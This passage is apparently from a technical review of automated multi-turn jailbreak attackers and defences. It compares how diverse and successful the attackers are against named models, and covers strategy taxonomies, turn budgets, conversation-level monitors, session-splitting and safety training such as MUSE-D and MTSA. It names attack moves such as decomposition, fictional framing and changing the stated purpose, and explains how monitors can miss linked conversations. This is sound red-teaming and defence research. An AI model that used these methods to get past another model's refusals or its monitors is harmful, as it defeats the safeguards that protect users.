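Another approach is to label the moves in an attack and count them. During CoFiBreak's training, a language model reads each turn and marks which of seven strategies, if any, the turn uses. (The paper calls them strategies, but a label on one turn is closer to an attack action.) The counts become shares, so if an attacker asks one background question and then changes the stated purpose in each of the next four turns, the shares are 0.2 and 0.8.

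Entropy summarises how evenly the shares are spread. For shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on,

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

| Actions used | Shares | Entropy | Effective number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0 bits | 1 |
| Two, equally often | ½, ½ | 1 bit | 2 |
| Four, equally often | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 2 bits | 4 |

The last column is 2 to the power of H. The uneven mix of 0.2 and 0.8 has an entropy of 0.72 bits, equivalent to about 1.6 equally frequent actions.

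The entropy of pooled conversations does not distinguish variety within conversations from variety between them. If four conversations each contain only one action, and that action is different in each, the pooled shares are a quarter each and the entropy is 2 bits. The pooled entropy is also 2 bits if every conversation contains all four actions equally. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual conversations gives 2 bits in the first case and 0 in the second. This difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and CoFiBreak's training reward is a compromise between it and the pooled entropy. Neither measures the order of actions, so a conversation that escalates gradually can have the same entropy as one that starts with its boldest question.

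### Counting the strategies that succeed

Entropy measures how evenly the moves are used. To measure how many work, Song and colleagues count the distinct strategies found in successful conversations, using a separate list of 397 strategies. Each strategy counts once per conversation, however many turns use it.

An attacker with 80 successes has more chances to show new strategies than one with 20, so a fair comparison needs equal numbers of successes. Song and colleagues borrow a method that ecologists use to compare species counts from samples of different sizes. They shuffle each attacker's successes 80 times and calculate the average number of distinct strategies after one success, two successes and so on. At SEMA's total number of successes on HarmBench, CoFiBreak had shown 1.9 times as many strategies as SEMA against GPT-5-mini, 1.6 times as many against Claude Opus 4.6 and twice as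 many against Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describes a similar correction for Self-BLEU that compares random subsets of equal size.

Even with equal numbers of successes, a five-turn attacker has an advantage over the single-message attackers in the same test, because each turn gives a conversation another chance to collect labels. The comparison with SEMA is more informative because SEMA is also a multi-turn attacker.

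### How the labels shape the result

Counts depend on the taxonomy (the list of possible labels), so those based on different taxonomies aren't comparable. With seven categories, entropy can't exceed 2.8 bits, and two quite different kinds of role-play may get the same label. With 397 categories, near-synonyms may count as separate discoveries, and Song and colleagues did not merge similar entries for their main results.

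Labels are also partly confounded by topic. One entry in the longer list covers requests for suppliers of illicit goods, which describes what the attacker wants as much as how the attacker asks. An attacker could appear to have found a new strategy just because the test set contained a new kind of request.

The labelling model also adds errors. For the longer list, an embedding model first picks the 20 entries closest to each turn, and GPT-4o-mini chooses among them. A strategy outside those 20 can't be counted, and since embeddings respond strongly to topic, the shortlist may favour entries that match the turn's subject. GPT-4o-mini must support every label with an exact quotation of at least 15 characters. This guards against invented evidence, but the model can still give a real quotation the wrong label. It would be sensible to have people label a sample of conversations and a second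 model repeat the labelling, to see whether the ranking of attackers stays the same.

### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Do the tests cover different kinds of harm? | Categories of target requests |
| Does the attacker repeat its phrases? | Self-BLEU on equal-sized samples |
| Do attempts at one request differ in content? | Distance within a request, with the request removed |
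| At which turns do those attempts differ? | Per-turn distance, reported for each turn |
| Does the attacker reuse one script for many requests? | Distance across requests, with the request removed |
| Does a conversation mix several actions? | Entropy of its labelled shares |
| Do different conversations rely on different actions? | Pooled entropy minus the average entropy per conversation |
| How many different strategies broke the model? | Distinct strategies at equal numbers of successes |

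No single number can replace this list. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) describes word overlap and embedding distance as the popular definitions of diversity for trained attackers, but neither directly answers the last question, which may be the one a defender cares about most. A person should also read some of the conversations, because Beutel and colleagues found that attacks from one earlier method seemed diverse by their measures but looked fairly uniform to a human reader.

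### Failed and off-target attacks

Attacks can be very diverse without succeeding. In Beutel and colleagues' test on GPT-4 Turbo, the most diverse attacker succeeded only 1% of the time, as measured by OpenAI's moderation tool. Beutel and colleagues also found that an attacker could raise its diversity by adding arbitrary text, so they penalised long prompts. To exclude failed attacks, Hong and colleagues measure diversity only among prompts whose replies exceed a toxicity threshold.

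Intent drift has a similar effect. One reader's questions might end up at inheritance law, another's at the author's childhood and a third's at the price of old houses. These conversations are far apart in any embedding, but none of them shows a new way to get the ending, so averaging them with the successes would overstate the diversity of the attacker's successful methods.

Measuring diversity only among successful attacks makes the result depend on the judge that decides which attacks succeed. A general safety classifier would count the leak about the narrator's invented brother as a success, which may raise the measured diversity. Song and colleagues give diversity credit during training only when the score that multiplies alignment by risk and detail exceeds 0.45. The leak about the invented brother scored 0.18 in the earlier example, so it would earn no credit.

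Leaving out off-target replies would lose useful information, because a defender needs to know whether an attacker who misses the target reply draws out the same secret every time or different ones. The clearest report would give the number of conversations and their diversity separately for on-target successes, harmful off-target replies and harmless failures. For the off-target group, it would also measure how varied the victim model's replies are, since ten different conversations may all have leaked the same fact.

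## Whether more varied attacks succeed more often

The most direct way to test whether variety helps is to take some of it away. Yan and colleagues did this with MUSE, whose attacker can ask for background (expansion), ask for part of the answer (decomposition) or change the stated purpose (redirection). They removed one kind of action at a time and ran each version five times against Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024. GPT-4o judged the answers. These are the average success rates:

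| Actions available | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 35.8% | 22.2% |
| No expansion | 30.0% | 18.6% |
| No decomposition | 29.1% | 14.6% |
| No redirection | 30.7% | 17.8% |

Every removal lowered the success rate, by 3.6 to 7.6 percentage points. Repeated runs of the same version varied much less, with standard deviations of 0.4 to 1.8 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Yan and colleagues describe expansion as particularly effective on HarmBench, but in their figures, removing decomposition lowered the success rate most on both test sets. On HarmBench, the success rates after the three removals were within 1.6 points of one another. On JailbreakBench, removing decomposition reduced the number of successful attacks by about a third.

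Each kind of action therefore contributes something that the other two can't fully replace. But removing one kind both reduces the attacker's variety and takes away a kind that may be effective on its own. The ablation doesn't include results for each kind alone, which would help separate these explanations. Mixing would add almost nothing if decomposition alone reached 35% on HarmBench, but it would matter a great deal if each kind alone reached only 15%.

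The test also can't show whether mixing helps within a conversation or across requests. A single conversation may need several kinds of action, such as background questions followed by a change of purpose. Or different kinds may work on different requests, so an attacker with all three is more likely to have the right one for each. The reduced versions did worse even though having fewer actions made their search easier, cutting the number of possible five-turn sequences from 243 to 32.

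### One strategy repeated, or many strategies

Variety can also come from chance. If the attacker is a language model that picks its words partly at random, ten runs of the same plan produce ten different conversations. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a prepared pool of strategies adds anything to this. They compared two ways of writing messages, keeping the rules for refining them and deciding what to do next the same. One used Crescendo's single strategy of gradual escalation, with the randomness increased so that each run took a different course. The other used a different strategy from X-Teaming's pool for each run.

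Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs. X-Teaming's rate rose more slowly as it worked through its pool, and the two ended at about the same level. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attacker doesn't need a long list of named strategies, as long as it writes good conversations that expose different weaknesses.

The comparison changes both the message writer and the source of variety, and Crescendo's writer was the strongest in the paper's other tests. X-Teaming's pool may therefore have made up for weaker messages. If so, a pool combined with Crescendo's writer might have done better than either method.

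A single strategy doesn't necessarily produce uniform attacks either. When Song and colleagues tested CoFiBreak, they measured how much attempts at the same HarmBench request differed with the topic removed. Crescendo, which uses one strategy, scored 0.290, close to X-Teaming's 0.296. Zhang and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence against variety, and better evidence that variety can come from random choices within one plan as well as from a list of plans.

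### Comparing attackers

If variety raised success strongly, the more diverse attackers should generally be the more successful ones. Song and colleagues compared seven multi-turn attackers on AdvBench, with ten attempts at each request. Their diversity score compares attacks across requests after removing the topic:

| Attacker | Diversity | Success on Llama-3.1-8B | Success on Claude Opus 4.6 |
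|---|---|---|---|
| SEMA | 0.174 | 97.1% | 24.4% |
| X-Teaming | 0.209 | 90.4% | 18.4% |
| ActorBreaker | 0.210 | 28.1% | 5.4% |
| GOAT | 0.223 | 55.2% | 2.1% |
| Crescendo | 0.259 | 85.8% | 36.0% |
| TROJail | 0.340 | 65.8% | 11.0% |
| CoFiBreak | 0.363 | 98.8% | 71.0% |

(GOAT is an automated attacker from 2024 that chooses among named strategies.)

Leaving CoFiBreak aside, the least diverse attacker, SEMA, was the most successful on Llama-3.1-8B, and the most diverse, TROJail, came fourth of six. On Claude Opus 4.6, Crescendo was both more successful and more diverse than SEMA, but across the six attackers there was almost no overall relationship between diversity and success. SEMA's last place for diversity depends partly on the measure. When Song and colleagues compared attempts within each request, again with the topic removed, ActorBreaker was slightly less diverse than SEMA.

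The seven attackers differ in too many other ways for the table to show whether variety helps. Some train against a victim and others don't, and their message writers vary in quality. SEMA trained against Llama-3.1-8B, which helps explain its 97.1% success rate on that model. Song and colleagues also generated the attacks in advance and sent the same messages to each victim. This probably put Crescendo and X-Teaming at a disadvantage on Claude Opus 4.6, because both normally adapt to the victim's replies. The table does show that an attacker doesn't need variety to be strong, and that variety alone isn't enough.

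### How attempts raise the success rate

Varied attackers often make more attempts, and more attempts raise the success rate even when nothing else changes. ASR@k, the share of requests for which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, makes this explicit. If attempts are independent and request *i* gives way with probability *pᵢ* each time, then

ASR@k = average over all requests of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵏ

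Suppose one attacker has a 0.2 chance of succeeding on each attempt at any request, independently of its other attempts. All ten attempts at a request fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, so its ASR@10 is 89%. A second attacker always succeeds on one fifth of the requests and never on the rest. Its ASR@10 is only 20%, because further attempts repeat the same outcomes. Both attackers have an ASR@1 of 20%. A table that reported results from ten attempts for one attacker and a single attempt for the other could therefore make two equally good attackers look very different.

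Variety raises ASR@k when strategies fail on different requests. Suppose that asking about critics works every time on one fifth of all novels, and that posing as a translator works every time on another fifth. A reader who makes ten attempts with either approach gets 20% of the endings, while a reader who makes five attempts with each gets 40%. If both approaches work on the same novels, the second reader also gets only 20%. A diversity score doesn't distinguish between these two situations.

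Real attackers fall between the two extremes. The next table takes Song and colleagues' results for Claude Opus 4.6 on HarmBench. The middle column shows what ASR@10 would be if every request were equally easy and all attempts were independent:

| Attacker | ASR@1 | ASR@10 if equal and independent | Measured ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoFiBreak | 13.2% | 76% | 52.8% |
| Crescendo | 10.7% | 68% | 40.9% |
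| SEMA | 6.3% | 48% | 24.5% |
| ActorBreaker | 3.8% | 32% | 10.7% |
| X-Teaming | 3.2% | 28% | 20.1% |
| TROJail | 2.5% | 22% | 15.1% |

(The table omits GOAT, whose first attempts succeeded on only one request.)

All six attackers fall short of the figures in the middle column, partly because some requests are harder than others. Xiong and colleagues sorted requests by how many of eight existing attacks had failed on them. Their own attacker, which wasn't one of the eight, succeeded less often on the harder requests and needed more turns.

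Similarity between attempts may also account for some of the shortfall. ActorBreaker and SEMA, whose attempts vary least within a request, reached only about a third and a half of the figure in the middle column, respectively, while the other four reached between 60% and 72%. This pattern would be expected if near-copies tend to fail together, but the evidence is limited. ActorBreaker's 3.8% is only six of 159 requests, and on GPT-5-mini, SEMA and the much more varied CoFiBreak both reached about half of the corresponding figure.

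Judge errors also affect any comparison of ASR@k, because each extra attempt gives the judge another chance to count a failed reply as a success. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of failed replies, and its errors are independent, ten failed attempts have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false success.

The second is that attempts differ in how much computation they use. Song and colleagues report that one attack by SEMA takes a single call to a local model and 760 tokens, while one by Crescendo takes 11 calls and about 26,500 tokens, including replies from the victim and checks by a judge. Giving each attacker ten attempts therefore lets Crescendo use far more computation.

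### What the search budget changes

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of budget directly. In their cross-check of judges, the five attacks had their original budgets, with up to 50 exchanges with the victim. The researchers also ran the attacks on the same 159 requests with at most ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. These are the success rates according to each attack's own judge:

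| Attack | GPT-4o, full budget | GPT-4o, limited | GPT-5, full budget | GPT-5, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 81.1% | 45.9% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 56.6% | 31.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 71.1% | 65.4% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 24.1% | 24.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 35.2% | 15.1% |

X-Teaming and ActorBreaker, the two attacks that rely on a choice of strategies or starting points, succeeded much less often under the limited budget. ActorBreaker lost more than half its successes on both models. These drops may not be due to the loss of variety, because the budget removed most of the attempts as well as the chance to restart with a second strategy. Chain of Attack has only one strategy and normally goes back and tries again when a conversation isn't working, yet it lost 35 points on GPT-5, more than any other attack.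 Losing attempts can evidently reduce success as much as losing both attempts and strategies.

Crescendo's five-point rise on GPT-4o is a difference of eight requests. A smaller budget is unlikely to make an attack stronger, so the rise is probably due to chance or some other difference between the settings.

The budget also changes which attack appears best. When Zhang and colleagues counted only replies that all three judges accepted, X-Teaming led on all four victims with the full budget. Under the limited budget, Crescendo led on three of them (GPT-4o and both sizes of Llama-3), and X-Teaming kept its lead only on GPT-5, by 25.2% to 18.3%. X-Teaming's pool of strategies may therefore be worth having if a tester can run 50 exchanges per request, but Crescendo's single plan may work better with ten.

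Attack success on newer models also depends on the turn budget. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) ran X-Teaming and ActorBreaker for five turns on 159 HarmBench requests, then allowed each failed conversation five more. X-Teaming's success rate rose from 13.8% to 22.0% on GPT-5.6 Luna and from 46.5% to 54.7% on Gemini 3.8 Flash. ActorBreaker's rose from 8.2% to 15.1% on Luna and from 26.4% to 46.5% on Flash. Across six target models, the average gains were 8.8 points for X-Teaming and 14.2 for ActorBreaker. The rates could not have fallen, because only failed conversations received extra turns, but the size of the gains shows how much a five-turn limit can understate what an attacker could achieve.

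Xiong and colleagues tested TROJail against three small open models and found that raising the turn limit increased its success rate, but by less each time. For two of the models, allowing more than about four turns produced almost no new successes.

An attack doesn't always need all the turns spent finding it. Wei and colleagues took successful conversations, removed the earliest attacker messages and sent the rest unchanged to the victim in a new conversation. In 111 successful five-turn conversations by X-Teaming, about half of the messages were enough, on average, to reach the same score. In the novel example, a reader might ask about the family, the house, the lawyer and the narrator's plans before getting the ending, then find that the last two questions work without the first two.

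This weakens the idea that a successful conversation needs all of its varied moves. The early questions may still have been necessary for discovering the later ones, as Wei and colleagues point out. Their method also somewhat favours short conversations. It replays several shortened versions, each with newly generated replies, and reports the shortest one that works, so a single lucky reply can make a conversation look easier to shorten than it is.

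### Repeating a single message

A five-turn conversation gives the victim model five chances to make a mistake, so a fair comparison with single-message attacks might allow them several attempts too.

In *MultiBreak*, Song and colleagues compared multi-turn conversations with single messages written for the same requests by ADV-LLM, a trained single-message attacker. The conversations succeeded more often, but each attack had only one attempt, so the comparison did not test how well repeated single messages would do. The conversations also had an advantage because the dataset includes only those that had already worked on some model.

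The CoFiBreak comparison is more informative here because single-message and multi-turn attackers each had ten attempts. The best single-message attacker on Claude Opus 4.6 was AutoDAN-Turbo, which draws on a library of strategies it built through exploration. Its success rate on HarmBench rose from 7.5% with one attempt to 22.0% with ten. The ten-attempt rate is higher than any multi-turn attacker's rate with one attempt, and close to the ten-attempt rates of X-Teaming (20.1%) and SEMA (24.5%).

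Repetition therefore explains much, but not all, of the apparent advantage of some multi-turn attacks. With ten attempts each, Crescendo reached 40.9% and CoFiBreak 52.8%, about twice AutoDAN-Turbo's rate or more. The relative gap was wider on GPT-5-mini, where AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 5.7% of requests, Crescendo on 18.2% and CoFiBreak on 35.2%, also with ten attempts. This fits the earlier experiment by Li and colleagues, in which building up to a request worked far better than rewording it up to ten times.

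### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

When success is the only reward, attackers trained by reinforcement learning tend to settle on a few patterns. Researchers call this collapse.

The reward explains much of why attackers settle on one approach. Suppose that background questions get the model to reveal a certain novel's ending 60% of the time, and the translator's story does so 50% of the time. An attacker that uses each approach half the time averages 55%, while one that only asks background questions averages 60%. The attacker therefore earns the most reward by dropping the translator's story entirely, although it is nearly as good. As the attacker uses the story less, it also collects less evidence about when the story works, so it has fewer chances to discover a novel on which the story would do better.

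The usual reward scores each attack on its own, so it is closer to ASR@1 than to ASR@10. A second attack that works for a different reason gets no more reward than a copy of the first.

Beutel and colleagues reported in 2024 that attackers trained only to succeed kept repeating nearly the same successful attack, while models that were only asked to write attacks produced varied but mostly ineffective ones. Giving the attacker many different goals improved its diversity scores, but the researchers noticed that it still relied on rather few tactics.

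ADV-LLM is an extreme case of low diversity, scoring 0.004 on AdvBench in Song and colleagues' test, where 0 would mean identical attacks. With ten attempts, it broke Llama-3.1-8B on 93.8% of requests but Claude Opus 4.6 on only 1.9%. A developer who tested it only on the Llama model would have thought it an excellent attacker.

An attacker can also collapse into a narrow range of attacks when nothing restricts what it may try. *SEMA* lists diverse attacks among its method's strengths, because the attacker explores without prepared strategies and produces different text from run to run. Yet SEMA has the lowest diversity score of the multi-turn attackers in the comparison table. Several people worked on both SEMA and CoFiBreak, so hostility to a rival method is unlikely to explain the low score. Both claims can hold because SEMA is free to use many approaches, but training on success does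 little to encourage variety.

Collapse isn't inevitable, however. TROJail had one of the highest diversity scores even though its main training has no explicit reward for diversity. Xiong and colleagues attribute this partly to a small term in the training that keeps the attacker's choice of words from becoming too predictable. They list the lack of a direct incentive for varied strategies as a limitation.

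### Rewarding variety

Rewarding attacks only for being different also rewards those that fail or drift off target.

Song and colleagues tested this by training CoFiBreak with the effectiveness threshold for diversity credit lowered to zero, then attacking Llama-3.1-8B five times on each of 30 HarmBench requests. Diversity rose from 0.259 to 0.321, but ASR@1 fell from 66.7% to 41.3%. ASR@5 fell much less, from 93.3% to 86.7%. Individual attacks succeeded far less often, but several different attempts at a request made up for most of the loss.

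The weight of the reward for variety also affects success. ASR@5 was 100% with a light reward, 93.3% at the weight used for the main results, and 73.3% at roughly twice that weight. With 30 requests, the first drop is only two requests, but the second is six more and probably reflects a real decline in success.

Xiong and colleagues ran a simpler test by adding a diversity reward to TROJail. The figures match their results for Mistral-7B, a small open model, with three attempts per request and the HarmBench classifier as judge:

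| Test set | Success, normal | Success, with diversity reward | Diversity, normal | Diversity, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 93.8% | 93.0% | 0.201 | 0.248 |
| StrongREJECT | 93.9% | 95.1% | 0.206 | 0.249 |

Diversity rose by about a fifth, but success barely changed. Xiong and colleagues suggest that broader exploration helped the attacker find more attacks on StrongREJECT, but the gain is fewer than four of 288 requests. Success was already near 94%, which also left little room for improvement. The result is almost no evidence that variety makes an attacker more successful, though it is good evidence that an attacker can add moderate variety without succeeding less often.

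A harder victim leaves more room, and there the comparison between SEMA and CoFiBreak is useful. Both train an attacker based on Llama-3.1-8B against the same victim and use the same measure of effectiveness, so the rewards for variety are the main known difference:

| Test set and victim | SEMA, ASR@1 | CoFiBreak, ASR@1 | SEMA, ASR@10 | CoFiBreak, ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 77.2% | 82.7% | 97.1% | 98.8% |
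| AdvBench, Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.4% | 27.9% | 24.4% | 71.0% |
| AdvBench, GPT-5-mini | 6.5% | 3.8% | 26.9% | 20.0% |
| HarmBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.6% | 68.6% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| HarmBench, Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.3% | 13.2% | 24.5% | 52.8% |
| HarmBench, GPT-5-mini | 5.7% | 10.7% | 23.3% | 35.2% |

On Claude Opus 4.6, CoFiBreak's ASR@10 was more than twice SEMA's on both test sets. This is the strongest evidence that training for variety can raise success on a model the attacker wasn't trained against. CoFiBreak's 52.8% on HarmBench is a better guide to its success on new requests than its 71.0% on AdvBench, because both attackers trained on 80% of AdvBench's requests. On GPT-5-mini, SEMA did better than CoFiBreak on AdvBench but worse on HarmBench.

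On Claude Opus 4.6, CoFiBreak's ASR@1 was twice SEMA's on HarmBench and six times SEMA's on AdvBench. Variety between attempts can't explain this, because ASR@1 counts only one attempt. The most likely explanation is that the reward kept alternative approaches in use during training, including some that worked poorly on Llama-3.1-8B but well on Claude. An approach chosen only for its success on one model may depend on that model's particular weaknesses.

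The choice of training victim can also improve transfer, without any reward for variety. Xiong and colleagues trained separate attackers against four open models and then tried each on the other three. The attacker trained on Mistral-7B, an easy victim, averaged a 94.3% success rate on that model and 55.9% on the others. The one trained on Gemma-2-9B, a harder victim, averaged 77.8% on that model and 84.6% on the others. An attacker that transfers well therefore isn't necessarily varied. SEMA and CoFiBreak trained on the same victim, so the choice of victim can't explain the difference between them.

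### Higher success and wider coverage

More varied attacks could raise the success rate, which is the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. They could also widen coverage, which is the number of different weaknesses the attacks reveal. One can improve without the other. On HarmBench, for example, SEMA and CoFiBreak both reached an ASR@10 of 98.1% against Llama-3.1-8B, but CoFiBreak's diversity score was 1.8 times as high.

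The difference between success rate and diversity becomes clear when the defender responds. Suppose one reader gets a publisher's assistant to reveal the endings of nine novels out of ten, always by posing as a translator. Another gets seven, using the translator story, critics' opinions, questions about the characters and a legal query about the will. If the publisher then trains the assistant to refuse the translator story, the first reader gets nothing, while the second may lose only one or two novels. The publisher also learns of three more weaknesses from the second reader's attempts.

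Coverage also matters because models fail in different ways. Song and colleagues labelled the successful HarmBench attacks on three newer models. Fictional framing was the most common approach against GPT-5-mini, while drawing out instructions one step at a time was the most common against Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker that knew only fictional framing would therefore have missed the main weakness of the latter two. The ten most common approaches accounted for only about half of all uses on each model (47% to 55%), and many rarer ones made up the rest.

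CoFiBreak leads SEMA more clearly in the range of strategies it uses than in how often it succeeds. When the two were compared at equal numbers of successes, CoFiBreak used up to twice as many strategies, so neither extra attempts nor a higher success rate can explain the difference. But several of the labelled strategies may exploit the same weakness, such as a readiness to help professionals, and correcting that weakness could stop them all. Blocking one successful approach at a time and checking which others still work would give a better count of distinct strategies.

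## What defences need to see and learn from

A monitor in a deployed product doesn't know the target request, so what it can detect depends partly on how much text it reads. Li and colleagues distinguish three levels of observation and match them to forms of attack:

| What the monitor reads | What it could notice in the novel example | Attacks that become visible |
|---|---|---|
| One turn | A reader asks outright how the novel ends | Openly harmful messages and replies |
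| One whole conversation | Questions about the family narrow to the final scene | Gradual escalation, and plans that change after a refusal |
| Linked conversations | Several chats try different routes to the ending, or each asks for one part of it | Branching and session-splitting |

In a branching attack, the attacker runs several related conversations and uses the results of some to steer the others. MUSE's tree search works this way. Each conversation may look ordinary, so a monitor has to detect that they share a target or an opening. In session-splitting, each conversation contains only a harmless-looking part of the task, and the attacker combines the answers elsewhere. A monitor would have to combine the same parts, which is presumably much harder if the attacker uses several accounts.

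Li and colleagues' experiments cover escalation and changing plans within a single conversation. Their conclusions about branching and session-splitting come from analysis, not tests. The levels aren't as distinct as the table suggests. The review lists Crescendo at the conversation level as an example of escalation, but at the turn level as an example of a changing strategy. Both placements can be right, because a gradual conversation may end with a message or reply that is openly harmful on its own.

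Reading more of the conversation doesn't guarantee better detection. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared defences for GPT-4o against five multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench requests. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 58.3% of the time on average. Three guard models that classify each turn separately reduced this to between 40.4% and 48.1%. Two detectors that track risk across the conversation reduced it less, to 50.2% and 54.2%.

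The guards may have been better classifiers, so the comparison doesn't show that conversation history is useless. A guard can also catch a multi-turn attack at its last step if the final reply is recognisably harmful, but it would have more trouble with an answer spread over several replies. The success rates leave out false alarms, and any guard can stop more attacks by blocking more conversations overall.

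Checking only the attacker's messages is less promising. Ren and colleagues found that Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, rated ActorBreaker's questions as much less likely to be unsafe than the original requests. Its ratings of Chain of Attack's questions also fell as the conversations went on, but that was because the questions were drifting away from the target. A falling risk score can therefore mean that an attack is well hidden or that it is failing.

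A monitor that reads whole conversations can act before they finish. Li and colleagues suggest updating the risk estimate after each turn and stepping in once it passes a threshold. They recommend measuring how early and how consistently such a monitor responds, as well as its final accuracy. If the publisher's monitor raises an alarm only after the assistant has revealed who owns the house and where the narrator goes, it has correctly identified the attack, but too late to keep most of the ending secret.

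### Training on the turns before a failure

A defence can also change the victim model. MUSE-D, the defensive half of Yan and colleagues' work, trains a model on both the failure and the turns that tend to precede it. It has four steps.

1. **Run the attack.** The researchers took harmful questions from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and used MUSE's search to attack Llama-3-8B.
2. **Find the risky turns.** MUSE's search already records the share of conversations through each action that succeeded. If this ratio exceeds a threshold, the turn counts as high-risk. They also kept the final exchanges of successful attacks, in which the model answered the original question.
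3. **Write a safer reply.** The model reviews its own reply at each of these points and rewrites it. The original and the rewrite form a training pair.
4. **Train the preference.** The model learns to make the safer reply more likely than the original, given the same conversation.

Suppose ten conversations about the novel included a question about why the house is empty, and seven of them went on to reveal the ending. The ratio for that question would be 0.7, so with a threshold of 0.5, the assistant's answer to it would enter the training data even if the answer gave nothing away by itself. The ratio is least reliable for questions that the search tried only once or twice.

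The training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method of learning from pairs of replies. For one pair, the quantity to minimise is

loss = −log σ( β log [π(*y*_safe) ÷ π₀(*y*_safe)] − β log [π(*y*) ÷ π₀(*y*)] )

Here *y* is the original reply and *y*_safe is the safer one. π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a reply, given the conversation so far, and π₀ is that probability before training. σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the preference.

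At the start, π and π₀ are equal, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the safer reply and halves that of the original, then with β = 1 the loss falls to −log 0.8, or about 0.22.

Yan and colleagues compared MUSE-D with ordinary DPO on HarmBench, using GPT-4o as judge. The table gives attack success rates under MUSE, which supplied the training conversations, and under ActorBreaker, which did not:

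| Victim | MUSE: original | MUSE: DPO | MUSE: MUSE-D | ActorBreaker: original | ActorBreaker: DPO | ActorBreaker: MUSE-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 36.0% | 3.5% | 1.5% | 14.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 44.5% | 7.0% | 5.5% | 13.0% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.5% | 54.5% | 47.5% | 57.0% | 38.5% | 14.5% |

On the Llama models, ordinary DPO accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The success rates come in half-point steps, which suggests a test set of 200 requests, so the difference between 3.5% and 1.5% is probably four requests. The best evidence for training on earlier turns comes from Qwen2.5-7B under ActorBreaker, where MUSE-D cut the success rate by a further 24 points. But MUSE itself still succeeded on almost half the requests against that model. All the training conversations came from attacks on Llama-3-8B, so they may have matched Qwen's weaknesses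 less well.

Some protection carried over to single-message attacks. On Llama-3-8B, the success rate of an attack that switches languages fell from 80.0% to 42.5%, but that of an attack that disguises requests as code only fell from 27.5% to 26.0%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the language-switching attack worked as well as before.

Yan and colleagues report little loss of general ability on tests of school mathematics, general knowledge, graduate-level science and conversation. The largest drop for Llama-3-8B was in conversation, from 7.14 to 6.71 out of 10. None of these tests measures whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound suspicious. This omission matters particularly for MUSE-D because some of its training pairs come from questions that are innocent in most conversations. The publisher's assistant could learn to evade every reader's questions about the empty house without any change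 in its mathematics score.

MUSE-D's method of choosing training pairs can also miss off-target harm. A turn gets a high ratio only if the conversation later produces an answer to the original question. If the assistant reveals that the narrator invented her brother, but then refuses in every continuation to reveal the ending, the search records no success. The training data therefore omits the leak, even though the publisher would want to correct it.

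### Whether varied dialogues protect against new attacks

A model trained on one kind of attack may learn to recognise its wording instead of its purpose. More varied training conversations might prevent this, but the available experiments test the idea only indirectly.

Ren and colleagues used ActorBreaker to build 1,680 safety examples from 600 harmful instructions. They aimed for three successful attacks per instruction, each from a different starting point, to make the data more diverse. A judge found the turn where the victim model first gave a harmful reply, and the researchers replaced that reply with a refusal. They trained Llama-3-8B on these examples and ordinary instructions.

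Training on 500 examples reduced ActorBreaker's success rate on HarmBench from 78% to 34%, and more than tripling the data lowered it only to 32%. The training method made a larger difference. Circuit breakers, which disrupt a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content, reduced the rate to 28.0% with single-message training data and 16.5% with the multi-turn data.

The circuit-breaker comparison is good evidence for training on conversations, but all these tests used the same attack that generated the training data, so they don't show how the model would handle an unfamiliar one. Training directly on the examples also lowered the model's scores, from 77.9% to 73.3% in school mathematics and from 58.5% to 52.4% in programming. As with MUSE-D, the tests didn't include harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse.

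*MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained an attacker and a victim against each other. The attacker earned rewards for harmful results and for variety, and could use role-play, decomposition, a reversed purpose (such as asking how to prevent something) or a mix of these. After each round, the improved attacker faced the improved victim. Training ran for three rounds, each with 600 harmful targets and 1,000 harmless prompts.

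The victim's training also accounted for what happens later in a conversation. At a given turn, the method generates two replies and continues the conversation from each to its end. It scores both outcomes for safety and helpfulness, then trains the model to prefer the reply that led to the better outcome. If one answer about the house leads to the novel's ending three turns later and another doesn't, the assistant learns to prefer the second answer, even if both looked harmless at the time. MUSE-D gets similar information from its search tree.

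Guo and colleagues then tested Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, against two attacks that hadn't generated its training conversations. GPT-4o judged the results on 200 AdvBench requests:

| Training | ActorBreaker | RedQueen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 57.5% |
| One round | 24.5% | 31.0% |
| Two rounds | 17.0% | 24.5% |
| Three rounds | 12.5% | 19.5% |

(RedQueen hides the harmful purpose in a prepared scenario.)

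These results suggest that the protection works against attackers not used in training. However, Guo and colleagues chose the training attacker's four approaches by sorting existing multi-turn attacks into categories, so some moves in the test conversations were probably familiar to the victim, even though the conversations were new. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the attacker's skill, the amount of data and the training method all contributed to the results.

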